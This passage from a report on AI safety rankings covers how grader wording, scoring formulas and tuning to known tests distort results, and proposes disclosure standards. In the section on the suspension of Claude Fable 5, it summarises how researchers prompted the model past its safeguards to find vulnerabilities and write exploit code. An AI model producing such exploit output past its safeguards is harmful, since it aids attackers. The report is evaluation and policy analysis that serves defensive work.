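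A large change in a model's rate doesn't always affect whether it passes. DeepSeek V3's rate varied by 24 points across wordings, more than any other model's, but it fails a 10% threshold under every wording. GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2.1 points, but that is enough to make it fail a 5% threshold under five wordings. A buyer therefore needs to know how close a score is to the threshold as well as how much it varies.

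### A tender

Many buyers award points instead of setting a pass mark. In this invented tender, 60 points are for price and service and 40 are for safety, using a formula that purchasing offices often apply to prices:

safety points = 40 × (lowest harmful-response rate among the bidders ÷ this bidder's rate)

Bidder A's product uses Claude Sonnet 4-6 and bidder B's uses GLM-5. The rates come from two of Zhang's wordings, and the points for price and service are made up.

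| Wording | Bidder | Rate | Safety points | Price and service | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | A | 5.8% | 40.0 | 50 | **90.0** |
| Lenient | B | 7.9% | 29.4 | 55 | 84.4 |
| Strict | A | 16.8% | 35.7 | 50 | 85.7 |
| Strict | B | 15.0% | 40.0 | 55 | **95.0** |

A wins under the lenient wording and B under the strict one, although both models gave the same answers each time.

The formula makes this worse because it awards points according to the ratio between bidders' rates of harmful answers. A bidder with 4 harmful answers out of 400 would get twice the safety points of a bidder with 8, though the difference could easily be chance. The formula also fails when a bidder's rate is zero. MiniMax M2 scored 0.0% under one wording, and if it had been among the bidders, all the others would have got no safety points, so GPT-4.1, at 5.0%, would have done no better than DeepSeek V3, at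 20.3%.

A change in wording can change which bid wins even if the safety ranking stays the same, so a buyer who checks only that the ranking is stable can miss the problem. Kimi K2.5 had a lower rate of harmful responses than DeepSeek V3 under every wording. Suppose a different tender deducts one point for each percentage point of harmful responses, and the DeepSeek bid is 15 points better on price. Under one wording, the rates are 13.3% for DeepSeek and 3.9% for Kimi, so DeepSeek scores 9.4 points lower on safety and still wins. Under another, they are 37.4% and 17.7%, so the safety gap grows to 19.7 points and Kimi wins by 4.7.

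### When everyone uses the same index

Mistakes by separate testers partly cancel out. If 25 buyers each test a model themselves, some will overrate it and others will underrate it, so their average will be close to the truth. If all 25 read the same index, they share its error. With a shared error and a separate one for each buyer, the typical error of the average is:

√(shared error² + separate error² ÷ number of buyers)

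If both errors are typically 5 points, the combined error is 7.1 points for one buyer and 5.1 for 25. Even with 10,000 buyers it would be 5.0, because adding buyers reduces only the second error.

Zhang's results contain a shared error of this kind. In one group of three wordings that were meant to be equivalent, switching from the first to the third raised all six models' rates by 1.3 to 18 points. If a publisher happened to choose the third wording, every buyer with a fixed pass mark would reject more models than intended, and every insurer that used the rates to calculate premiums would charge more. Buyers who only compare models would be affected less, because the order mostly stayed the same.

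A shared index can also look like several sources. A procurement officer might see a model's score in a newspaper, the vendor's proposal and an insurer's questionnaire, and conclude that three parties agree. If all three took the score from the same index, the officer has only one piece of evidence. Comparing the three scores would not reveal a mistake in the index, whereas separate tests could expose it by producing different results.

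A widely used index does have advantages, since more people check it and its publisher can correct a mistake for all its readers at once. Twenty-five procurement offices inexperienced in testing might also all make the same beginner's mistake. But because an index's errors don't cancel out across buyers, it needs to be considerably better than a buyer's own test to compensate.

### Tuning to a known test

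A vendor that knows the test can raise its score without making its product much safer. Suppose a model answers 40 of a benchmark's 400 public requests harmfully, a rate of 10%. The vendor adds a filter that blocks those 40 requests and close paraphrases of them. The model's harmful-answer rate on the benchmark falls to zero, but it would still answer about 40 of 400 new requests of the same kind harmfully.

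The vendor can inflate its score without intending to cheat. Its engineers might look at the failures, fix them one by one, and run the test again, which is how people normally improve software. But once they have used the test to decide what to fix, the test is no longer a fair sample of the system's behavior.

Testing many versions and publishing the best result has a similar effect. If 20 versions of a product all truly fail on 10% of requests, and the vendor tests each on its own random set of 400, the lowest measured failure rate will be about 7% by chance. Keeping the questions private prevents vendors from tuning to them, but not from publishing the best of many results if they can submit as many versions as they like.

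Tuning models to the test damages a ranking more than a mistake that affects every model equally, because only some vendors will do it. A buyer who relies on the ranking then favours the vendors that tried hardest to score well.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On the evening of 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department acted on a disputed safety finding and ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse, and only a small group of trusted partners got Mythos. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both off for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

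The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), citing a copy seen by Bloomberg News, reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. He acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to a letter to him published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). Law professor Alan Rozenshtein wrote that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

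Anthropic described the cause in more detail in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, something its safeguards should have blocked. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The government issued the order after learning of their report.

Anthropic tested whether other models could do the same and found that many less capable ones spotted the same flaws, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8. All eight models it listed for the exploit could reproduce the demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, which is small and much older. If these results are right, the order removed a product because of an output that anyone could get from other models.

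Administration officials gave a very different account. Rozenshtein quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites unnamed officials and people close to the company.

| Disputed point | Administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak opened | The full hacking abilities of the more advanced model | Routine defensive work, with nothing specific to Mythos |
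| How serious it was | It enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" | It found a few minor flaws that were already known |
| What the government asked for | A fix or a withdrawal, which Anthropic refused | A withdrawal within 90 minutes, without details; Anthropic never refused a fix |

The finding about weaker models counts strongly against the order, but it doesn't settle the dispute. It comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back, and it covers only the outputs in the report. A method that gets one blocked task past the safeguards might also work for a more dangerous one, and rerunning the first task on other models can't rule that out. Anthropic did make the most important claim, that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos.

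The government's evidence is harder to assess. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When asked whether his own bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and that no such review was required. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the original and later safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is hard to reconcile with an urgent need to withdraw the model, although CAISI could have thought the safeguards strong in general and still considered this gap serious.

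The officials acted on a report that one model's safeguards had failed, not on a ranking, and such a report doesn't show whether the model is more dangerous than its competitors. A fair comparison on the same task would have been more useful than the jailbreak alone. Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to score jailbreaks on four criteria: how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how easy they are to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first. Developers have an interest in a scale that makes most jailbreaks look minor, so someone else should probably apply it.

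The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to collaborate on future releases, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. This was a reasonable repair, but Anthropic built the classifier to stop that technique, so the figure has the weakness of any score on a known test. The success rate against an unreported technique could be much lower. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

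The order left customers who had built on Fable without it for almost three weeks, and Anthropic wrote of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The financial loss is unknown. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic cites the suspension as an example of how government action could hurt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Anthropic also warns there of "material revenue losses", but that phrase refers to events in February, when the president told federal agencies to stop using its models and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk.

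### Hallucination rates sold to hospitals

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts clinical notes and summaries from patients' records. Healthcare Dive reported that its advertising put the rate of "critical" hallucinations (false or misleading statements generated by the software) below 0.001% and the rate of "severe" ones below one in 100,000. These are the same rate, which a hospital buyer might not have noticed.

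Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies on 18 September 2024 in *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*. His office alleged that the rates were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals used the product, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

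A rate that low is very hard to prove. To be 95% confident that severe errors occur in fewer than one in 100,000 summaries, someone would have to check about 300,000 and find no severe errors. At two minutes each, that would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, so it had enough to check. The strength of its evidence depends on how many of them a qualified person had checked and what that person counted as severe.

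The five-year settlement deals mainly with the second part of that question. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* says that Pieces must clearly disclose what its metrics mean or have an independent auditor substantiate them. Pieces denied any wrongdoing. It told HIPAA Journal that it "believes strongly" that its rate is accurate, and complained that the attorney general's press release had misrepresented the agreement. It also pointed out that the settlement was not financial.

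No court decided whether the rate was wrong, so the case does not prove that hospitals relied on a false number, let alone that this harmed a patient. It concerns a seller's performance claim, and Pieces did not publish a ranking or claim a place on one. But the hospitals got a precise figure without the definitions they needed to interpret it, a problem that would be familiar to anyone who has tried to use a safety ranking.

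### Weapons scanners in schools

The harm is more visible in the case of Evolv Technologies, which sells security scanners that use AI to look for weapons. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accused the company of deceiving schools with false claims that its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items, work faster and more accurately than metal detectors, and cut labour costs by 70%. The scanners were in more than 800 schools across 40 states.

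According to the complaint, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that someone brought into a school in October 2022 and used to stab a student. School officials then increased the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. If that means half of the people screened, a school with 1,000 students would have to search 500 unarmed students every morning.

The scanner's detection rate and false alarm rate both depend on its sensitivity setting. At a low setting it might ignore laptops and water bottles, and at a high one it might catch more knives. A seller could measure the detection rate at the high setting and the false alarm rate at the low one. Both numbers would be accurate, but no school could get both at once. The FTC did not allege that Evolv had measured its rates this way, but a buyer should ask for both rates at the same setting.

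The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) contains the order that ended the case. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It may no longer make claims about accuracy, false alarms or test results without competent and reliable evidence. It also had to let some schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Schools that cancelled would owe nothing further, but the order did not refund what they had already paid.

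Schools could not cancel if they had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying, had bought 15 or more scanners, or had added scanners more than 45 days after first using them. Presumably these schools were excluded because they had their own experience of the product or were larger buyers, and had not relied only on its marketing. Running a pilot is good practice, but here it left a school worse off than one that had trusted the seller.

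NBC Chicago reported that Evolv said it had consistently encouraged customers to test the technology independently. It also reported that a school district in Utica, New York, cancelled its Evolv contract after a stabbing in 2022.

The stabbing is a real injury, but it is harder to show that the marketing caused it. A lawyer would have to establish that the school would otherwise have used something that would have found the knife. A metal detector probably would have. But if the school would otherwise have had no screening at all, it would have been no safer without Evolv's scanners.

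Evolv compared its own product with metal detectors, which is a little like ranking two products. The FTC's case against IntelliVision, a seller of facial recognition software, is closer because it involved a claim about rank. In December 2024 the agency alleged that IntelliVision had claimed one of the highest accuracy rates without supporting evidence, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Continues Efforts Against Deceptive AI Practices*. That case also ended in a consent order. But IntelliVision, like Evolv, made the claim about its own product, and the claim concerned accuracy and bias, not the safety of a language model.

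### What a buyer can recover from the seller

A buyer that chooses badly because of a public score usually has a contract only with the vendor. Software contracts commonly exclude any promise that isn't in the contract itself, so a score that appeared only in the sales presentation might not help the buyer at all. They also commonly cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees. If a hospital pays $200,000 a year and a faulty product costs it $2 million, it would bear $1.8 million of the loss even after winning its case.

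The buyer could write the score into the contract as a warranty. But a warranty that a model's harmful-response rate is "under 10% on HarmBench" would be almost useless unless it also specified the rest of the configuration. Kimi K2.5 would meet that limit under six of Zhang's wordings and exceed it under the other six. Each side could hire an expert who ran the benchmark honestly and got a result that supported that side.

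Laws against misleading statements avoid some of these difficulties, because a company generally can't escape such laws by putting a disclaimer in its contract. Texas and the FTC both relied on them. But regulators mostly use these laws to stop a claim, and the buyer may get little back. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the section of the law the FTC later used against Evolv does not let the agency recover money for customers. Even the right to cancel was controversial. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson thought it was a close question whether that remedy counted as an injunction, which the FTC may still seek (Ferguson). *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) supports the complaint but objects to that part of the order.

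### The Bathurst case

Suing the publisher of a rating is harder because the buyer normally has no contract with it. But in 2012 an Australian court allowed such a claim by Bathurst Regional Council and other local councils in New South Wales.

In 2006 the bank ABN AMRO created notes, a complicated investment whose value depended on the credit of large companies. The bank paid the credit-rating agency Standard & Poor's to rate them. The agency gave them AAA, its highest grade, which implies that default is extremely unlikely. A firm called Local Government Financial Services bought the notes and sold them to local councils, which lost most of the money they had invested when credit markets deteriorated.

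Justice Jayne Jagot of the Federal Court found that no reasonably competent agency could have given the notes that rating. Standard & Poor's had not properly checked a key assumption about market volatility that it accepted from the bank, which wanted the high grade. Jagot held that the rating was misleading and that the agency had been negligent towards the councils. She also found the bank and the firm that sold the notes liable. The Full Federal Court upheld the agency's liability in 2014.

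The agency argued that a rating is only an opinion, and its documents warned investors not to treat it as a recommendation. The courts accepted that a rating is an opinion, but held that an expert who publishes one also implies that it rests on reasonable grounds and was formed with reasonable care. The agency knew that investors would rely on the rating, and the councils had no realistic way to redo the modelling.

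Parts of this would apply to AI safety rankings. Their publishers write for buyers who can't run the tests themselves, and some take money from the developers they assess. A publisher that accepted a vendor's settings without checking them and then announced a top grade would be in a position somewhat like the agency's.

But the case has serious limits as a precedent. It applies Australian law, so courts elsewhere can ignore it. The rating was for one product, and the bank commissioned it to sell that product to a known type of investor. A free league table of 30 models is for anyone to use for any purpose, so it is harder to argue that the publisher took responsibility for a particular buyer's decision. A certificate for a named product, which the vendor pays for and shows to customers, would be closer to the rating in this case.

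The councils also had a rating that the judge considered indefensible. A buyer harmed by a fragile ranking might have nothing comparable. Zhang didn't find that any of the 12 wordings was wrong, so a publisher that used one of them could reasonably say it followed an accepted method. The buyer's best argument might be that the publisher knew the result was fragile and didn't mention it. Publishers such as MLCommons and Microsoft, which warn about the limits of their scores, would be in a better position than those that print only a number.

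American courts have been much more lenient with rating agencies. A month after Jagot's judgment, the federal appeals court covering Ohio rejected a claim by Ohio pension funds that had lost heavily on AAA-rated mortgage-backed investments. In *Ohio Police & Fire Pension Fund v. Standard & Poor's* (2012), the judges treated the ratings as predictive opinions and found that the agencies owed no duty to such a broad group of investors. Other American courts have held that the First Amendment protects ratings as speech on matters of public concern, so a claimant must show that the agency knew the rating was false or recklessly ignored the truth.

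The protection has limits. In *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley* (2009), a New York federal judge refused to apply it to ratings the agencies had given to a select group of investors rather than to the public. By that reasoning, an American publisher of a free public ranking would be fairly safe from a negligence claim, while one that sold private safety grades to a few insurers would be at greater risk. No court seems to have decided either question for an AI safety ranking.

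### Has a fragile ranking caused a loss?

The councils' losses are proven, and so is the interruption to Fable's customers, but neither came from an AI safety ranking. For the rankings themselves there is only plausible harm. To trace a loss to one, somebody would have to establish four things:

- the buyer relied on the ranking
- another reasonable configuration would have led it to choose a different model
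- the chosen model later caused a loss
- the other model would have avoided it

Losses caused by a fragile ranking could easily go unnoticed, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 companies choose a model mainly by its rank, and 200 of them would have chosen another model if the ranking had been configured differently. If 5% of those 200 have a serious incident, and the other model would have prevented half of the incidents, then five companies have suffered a loss because of the ranking. Those five may not know it.

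The lack of a known case is therefore weak evidence that fragile rankings are harmless. The rankings are also new, and lawsuits take years. A more comforting explanation is that few companies choose by rank alone, since many make a shortlist and then run their own trials.

The most likely harm is probably that a vendor with a good product loses a contract, as bidder A or bidder B did in the invented tender, or that a buyer pays more for a model that is no safer. Either harm would be less dramatic than an accident and would not make the news. But a company that loses a federal contract can protest to the GAO, and its lawyers could attack a published points formula. Such a protest may well be the first time anyone has to defend the wording of a judge's instructions in a legal proceeding.

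## What would a publisher have to disclose for others to rely on its ranking?

A publisher would have to disclose which version of each model it tested, how it accessed and questioned the model, how it graded the answers, and who paid for the work. It would also have to report how often the models' order changes under other reasonable settings. Together, existing proposals cover almost all of this, but only one of the main proposals covers changes in order, and none binds publishers of rankings.

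### What the proposals require

The closest thing to an official American standard is AI 800-2, CAISI's draft set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests. NIST announced the initial public draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments, including from procurement specialists, until 31 March. The draft covers choosing what to measure, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST doesn't seem to have published a final version.

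*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) built on the draft in July 2026. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union. It tells testers to grade all models in a comparison with the same grader and criteria, and to check an automated grader against human judgments on a representative sample. Testers should also record each change to a prompt or scoring guide, the reason for it and its effect. But the guidance excludes refusal tests and attempts to defeat safeguards, which are the tests most safety rankings use.

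Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada contributed a broader paper to the same network. *What information should AI evaluators share?* applies to evaluations of all kinds and lists five minimum disclosures: the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. If a language model did the grading, the tester should name its version, share the instructions it was given, and explain how far humans checked its work.

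The department also wants almost every evaluation to include a confidence interval. If a model passes 83 of 100 questions, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that passes 87 may be no better. But overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equally good. When both models answer the same questions, a publisher can compare them question by question and report an interval for the difference. This is usually more precise than comparing their separate intervals.

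The GRID card, which Li and colleagues proposed with their study of test settings, is the only one of these proposals designed around unstable rankings. It has six fields:

- the value of every setting, with a digital fingerprint of the model's parameters
- the score under those settings
- the lowest, average and highest scores across a named range of other settings
- how often a pass or fail verdict changes across that range
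- how often the order of the models changes
- what the tester did not vary

The fourth field uses a simple formula. If a share p of n settings gives a pass, then

share of pairs of settings that disagree = 2n/(n − 1) × p × (1 − p)

Mistral-7B scored above 50% on the TruthfulQA test under 24 of 48 settings. Two testers who picked different settings at random would disagree 51% of the time about whether the model passed a 50% threshold.

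Li and colleagues call the card a starting point and don't know of anyone who has adopted it. It has no fields for system prompts, moderation filters or the access route, and they would add these for official use.

In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published STREAM, a standard for developers' own reports on chemical and biological tests. A developer that follows it names the exact model version and the safeguards in force, describes how it tried to draw out the model's best performance, reports the uncertainty, and explains how any automated grader compared with humans. STREAM is better suited to tests of what a model can do than to tests of what it refuses to do.

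The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations that includes Transluce and METR, addressed a different problem in its AEF-1 standard of December 2025, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency when an outside organisation tests a developer's model. They matter most when the tester needs the developer's cooperation, and a publisher that tests models through ordinary paid access doesn't need it.

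The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, applies to developers of the most powerful models. Its Appendix 3 requires their evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity. Roughly, validity means that the result reflects the model rather than a flaw in the test, and that it carries over to real conditions. Developers send the full results to the European Commission's AI Office but generally publish only summaries, so a buyer may never see the best-documented evidence.

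AVERI, an American nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI developers, proposes four levels of assurance. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe how an auditor's access and confidence increase with each level. They also want findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds, for instance because the developer has changed the model.

The table compares the proposals. Its first column combines NIST's draft with the guidance from the international network and Canada. A dash means the item is not among a proposal's main requirements.

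| Disclosure | NIST and network | GRID card | STREAM | AEF-1 | AVERI | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version and date | Version | Fingerprint of the model | Version | — | Auditor checks from level 2 | To regulator |
| Access route and filters | Partly | Only in a proposed extension | Safeguards in force | Terms of access | Auditor can turn filters off | To regulator |
| Prompts and settings | Yes | Yes, except system prompt | Yes | — | Auditor can examine | Enough to reproduce the test |
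| Attack effort | Intended use only | — | — | — | Greater at higher levels | Must match likely misusers |
| Grader and agreement with humans | Both | Scoring method only | Both | — | — | — |
| Uncertainty | Confidence interval | Range over settings | Yes | — | Level of assurance | Partly |
| Rank reversals | — | Yes | — | — | — | — |
| Funding and conflicts | Yes | — | — | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Expiry | — | — | — | — | Yes | Updated reports |

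A publisher that reports attack success rates should also disclose how much effort went into the attacks. At a minimum, it should state the number of attempts per request, whether the attacker could adapt, and whether anyone tailored the attacks to the model. It can disclose these details without showing criminals how the attacks work.

### A specimen for the Artificial Analysis Safety Index

A disclosure works best on one page, where a buyer can find it without reading the whole methodology. The example below uses the launch article for Artificial Analysis's Safety Index, specifically the introduction, the notes to the main chart, and the explanation of why the score balances refusals against helpful answers.

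| Item | In the overview | Missing from the overview |
|---|---|---|
| Version and date | Results as of launch, with 26 of 56 models in the main chart | Exact version and test date for each model |
| Tests | FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA, OR-Bench-AA and AA-Safety-Adversarial | How the adapted tests differ from the originals |
| Access route and filters | Developers' own services for proprietary models; local copies without safety classifiers for open-weight models | Scores for open-weight models with a standard filter |
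| Prompts and settings | — | System prompt, reasoning level, randomness |
| Attack effort | "Common adversarial techniques" | Attempts per request, whether attacks adapt |
| Grader | — | Model, instructions, agreement with humans |
| Scoring | Refusals count for more than helpful answers | The exact weight |
| Uncertainty | — | Interval for each score and for close pairs |
| Rank reversals | — | Changes of order under other graders and weights |
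| Funding and conflicts | Names of the partners behind the accompanying list of risks | Who paid, and which ranked developers are customers |
| Expiry | A live leaderboard separate from the launch results | Events that make a score out of date |

The overview has these gaps, but the full method may not. The launch article has further sections on how the index works, which attack techniques it uses, and whether the model or the developer's service refused, which could fill several rows.

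A publisher would also have to explain how it adapted existing tests. *FORTRESS* (2025) is a public benchmark of risks to national security and public safety, and the "-AA" suffix suggests that Artificial Analysis uses its own version, so a buyer who looked up the original might read about a somewhat different test.

Other publishers already provide some of these items. Gray Swan dates its model reports, keeps a changelog, gives readers a way to report errors, and explains that its headline misuse figures measure the chance of a break within one attempt. The Stanford AIMS Lab releases the 36,450 individual results behind its XSTest page, which cover 81 models, and notes that the tests used no system prompt. Outsiders can use individual results to check whether a few questions decided the ranking. To try another grader, they would also need the text of the models' answers.

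### What a buyer, an insurer and a reporter need

A buyer also needs to know whether the tested system matches the one it will use. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* advises testers to access a system the way its users will and to reproduce production conditions. A ranking publisher can't do this for every customer, but it could score each model with and without a standard filter, so that most buyers would have a score closer to that of their own product.

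The buyer should also have a contractual right to retest after an update. The contract would have to specify the grader, its instructions and the number of requests. Suppose a model's harmful-response rate rises from 4% to 6% between two tests, each with its own random set of 400 requests. The margin of error on the difference is about 3 percentage points, so the rise could be due to chance. Each test would need roughly 900 requests to bring the margin down to 2 points.

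NIST released a draft evaluation framework in August 2026 that could help buyers who want their own test. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for building assessments around an organisation's needs instead of using one-size-fits-all tests.

An insurer needs evidence that worse scores go with more claims, like Marsh McLennan's comparison of Bitsight ratings with cyber incidents. A publisher can't supply that evidence alone, because insurers hold the claims data. But it can make the comparison possible by archiving old scores and the exact configuration used to produce them. If a customer makes a claim in 2028, the insurer has to know what the score was when the policy began and whether the publisher has changed its grader since.

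A reporter needs one sentence on what the publisher tested and whether the order is stable. For Zhang's experiment, it could be, "On 400 plain requests, Claude Sonnet 4-6 gave fewer harmful answers than GLM-5 under nine of 12 wordings of the grader's instructions." That is short enough for an article's second paragraph. The publisher should write the sentence itself, because many reporters work from the announcement.

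### Rules for credit, sustainability and security ratings

Before the 2008 financial crisis, many American regulations used credit ratings to determine which investments banks and funds could hold. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010, required federal agencies to remove those references and substitute other standards of creditworthiness. Bank regulators, for example, now expect a bank to check for itself that a borrower has adequate capacity to pay.

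The change slowly reduced official reliance on ratings. The Securities and Exchange Commission did not remove them from Regulation M, one of its trading rules, until 2023. The change did much less to reduce private reliance, and the three largest agencies still account for roughly 95% of outstanding ratings. A government that kept safety rankings out of its purchasing rules should therefore expect many officials to consult them anyway.

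Section 932 of the same Act is a better model for disclosure. With each rating, an agency must publish the five assumptions that would change the rating most if they proved wrong, with examples of how each affects it. The publisher of an AI safety ranking could similarly disclose its most important assumptions about its grader, its filters and the weights in its score. This list would be shorter than a full record of the configuration and more useful to most readers.

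Sustainability ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters, have a problem closer to that of AI safety rankings. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon compared six raters and found that their scores had an average correlation of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement. Credit ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's correlated at 0.92. Differences in how the sustainability raters measured the same attribute explained 56% of their disagreement, differences in which attributes they covered explained 38%, and differences in the weights they used explained only 6%. Readers given only the weights would therefore have learned little about why the scores differed.

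The EU responded with Regulation 2024/3005, which has applied since July 2026. It requires raters to obtain authorisation, publish their methods, and manage conflicts of interest, including by separating consulting from rating, but it does not require them to use the same method. The rules are too new to know whether they have improved investors' decisions. Disclosure could help an investor see why two raters disagree, even if it doesn't bring their scores closer together.

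An AI version of the separation rule would affect publishers that sell testing or security services to the developers they rank. Some would have to split their businesses, and a few might stop publishing free rankings if they could no longer use them to help sell those services. A milder first step would be to require publishers to disclose which ranked developers pay them.

In 2017 the US Chamber of Commerce published six principles for firms that rate companies' cybersecurity, covering transparency, disputes and corrections, accuracy, changes to the rating method, independence and confidentiality. Under these principles, a rated company can challenge an error, and raters should give notice before changing their method and explain the likely effect on existing scores. Leading raters endorsed the principles, but nobody can enforce them, and there is no good evidence that they made ratings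 more accurate. They did set a shared expectation that a rated company can see and dispute the data behind its score.

AI rankings need similar rules for corrections. For example, a public changelog would let readers see whether F5's matching tables for February and April 2026 were a mistake. Developers should be able to correct factual errors, such as the wrong model version, but not to delay publication because they dislike the result.

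### Keeping the test questions secret

The most common objection to disclosure is that vendors will train on published questions. This is a good reason to keep questions private, but not to hide the grader, the filters or the number of attempts. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recommends that testers withhold sensitive datasets and attack methods but explain how they built and validated them, perhaps with invented examples.

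It also suggests keeping part of any benchmark private to check whether vendors have trained their models to do well on the public part. Suppose a model answers 2% of 200 public requests harmfully and 10% of 200 similar private ones. The 8-point gap is well above its margin of error of about 4.6 points, so the vendor has probably tuned the model to the public set. The publisher should then rank the model on the private result.

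NIST is trying a stricter version, in which testers withhold the data from developers entirely. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme will start with models that process both images and text, so it won't immediately help anyone who ranks chatbots on safety.

Private questions can also leak during testing, because a tester that uses a developer's service sends the questions to the developer. The EU code commits developers not to store or analyse outside testers' inputs and outputs without permission. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that its external evaluators use settings under which the company retains no data. A ranking publisher should disclose whether it had such an arrangement with every developer it ranked. If only some developers could see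 the questions, they could have an advantage in the next edition.

### The cost of full reporting

Much of the common core takes little work to disclose, because the tester already knows the model version, settings, filters and number of attempts. STREAM includes a three-page template. Human checks on the grader and tests of whether the ranking order is stable take more work.

Even these need not cost much if the publisher has stored the answers. Regrading 400 answers from each of 56 models under 11 more wordings would take 246,400 gradings, or $1,232 at an assumed half a cent each. The human check would take 100 hours if two people each spent five minutes on each of 600 answers.

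Rerunning the models with other system prompts, filters or attacks would cost far more. A publisher can't avoid this by using someone else's estimate of how much scores vary, because the variation can depend on both the model and the benchmark. In a small follow-up by Li and colleagues, the XSTest score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model varied by 35 points across four settings, while the 32-billion-parameter version's score varied by only 7. On TruthfulQA, the larger model's score varied more, by 63 points compared with 49.

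UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body, reported from a meeting of the international network that evaluators have to prioritise because they have limited money, people and time. A small publisher could reasonably rerun only the pairs of models that are close together, where a reversal is most likely, and say that it hasn't tested the rest. A large publisher that sells its results to businesses has less excuse for leaving the rest untested.

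### Bands and ranges instead of ranks

Many readers ignore caveats, and news stories often leave them out. A publisher can address this by showing the uncertainty in the result itself. The usual suggestion is to publish bands instead of ranks.

Grouping scores into bands with fixed limits only partly helps. In an index included in EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, the models in second to 16th place score from 79 to 65, and all get a B. The shared grade correctly discourages a buyer from making much of a one-point lead, but it also treats models 14 points apart as equal. The model with 65 would drop to a C if it lost one point, so a small change can still look important.

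Grouping models that the test can't reliably tell apart is fairer, but sometimes no grouping fits the results. In Zhang's data, each of the five safest models often swapped places with the next in line, yet MiniMax M2 almost always ranked above GLM-5. Putting all five in one group would hide that difference, and splitting them at any point would separate two models that often swap.

Giving each model a range of possible ranks avoids this problem. In the table, the order of two models counts as settled if changing the wording reversed it in fewer than 20% of Zhang's redraws of the questions.

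| Model | Possible places |
|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 1–2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1–3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2–4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4-6 | 3–5 |
| GLM-5 | 4–5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6 |

The 20% limit is a choice, and a stricter one would widen some ranges. The ranges also reflect only changes to the wording of the grader's instructions, so they would be wider if Zhang had varied the filters or attacks too. The publisher would still have to add a short caveat beside the table, listing the settings it varied.

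### When disclosure isn't enough

A publisher can disclose everything and still run a bad test. For example, an early version of Li and colleagues' own software cut long prompts at the wrong end, so the model sometimes never saw the question. After they fixed this and seven other faults, one score changed by 51 points. A disclosure that listed only the settings would have been the same before and after the fixes.

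A vendor can also game a disclosure by reporting only the range of settings that favours its model, which makes its lead look stable on the GRID card. Someone else therefore has to choose the range, or at least check it.

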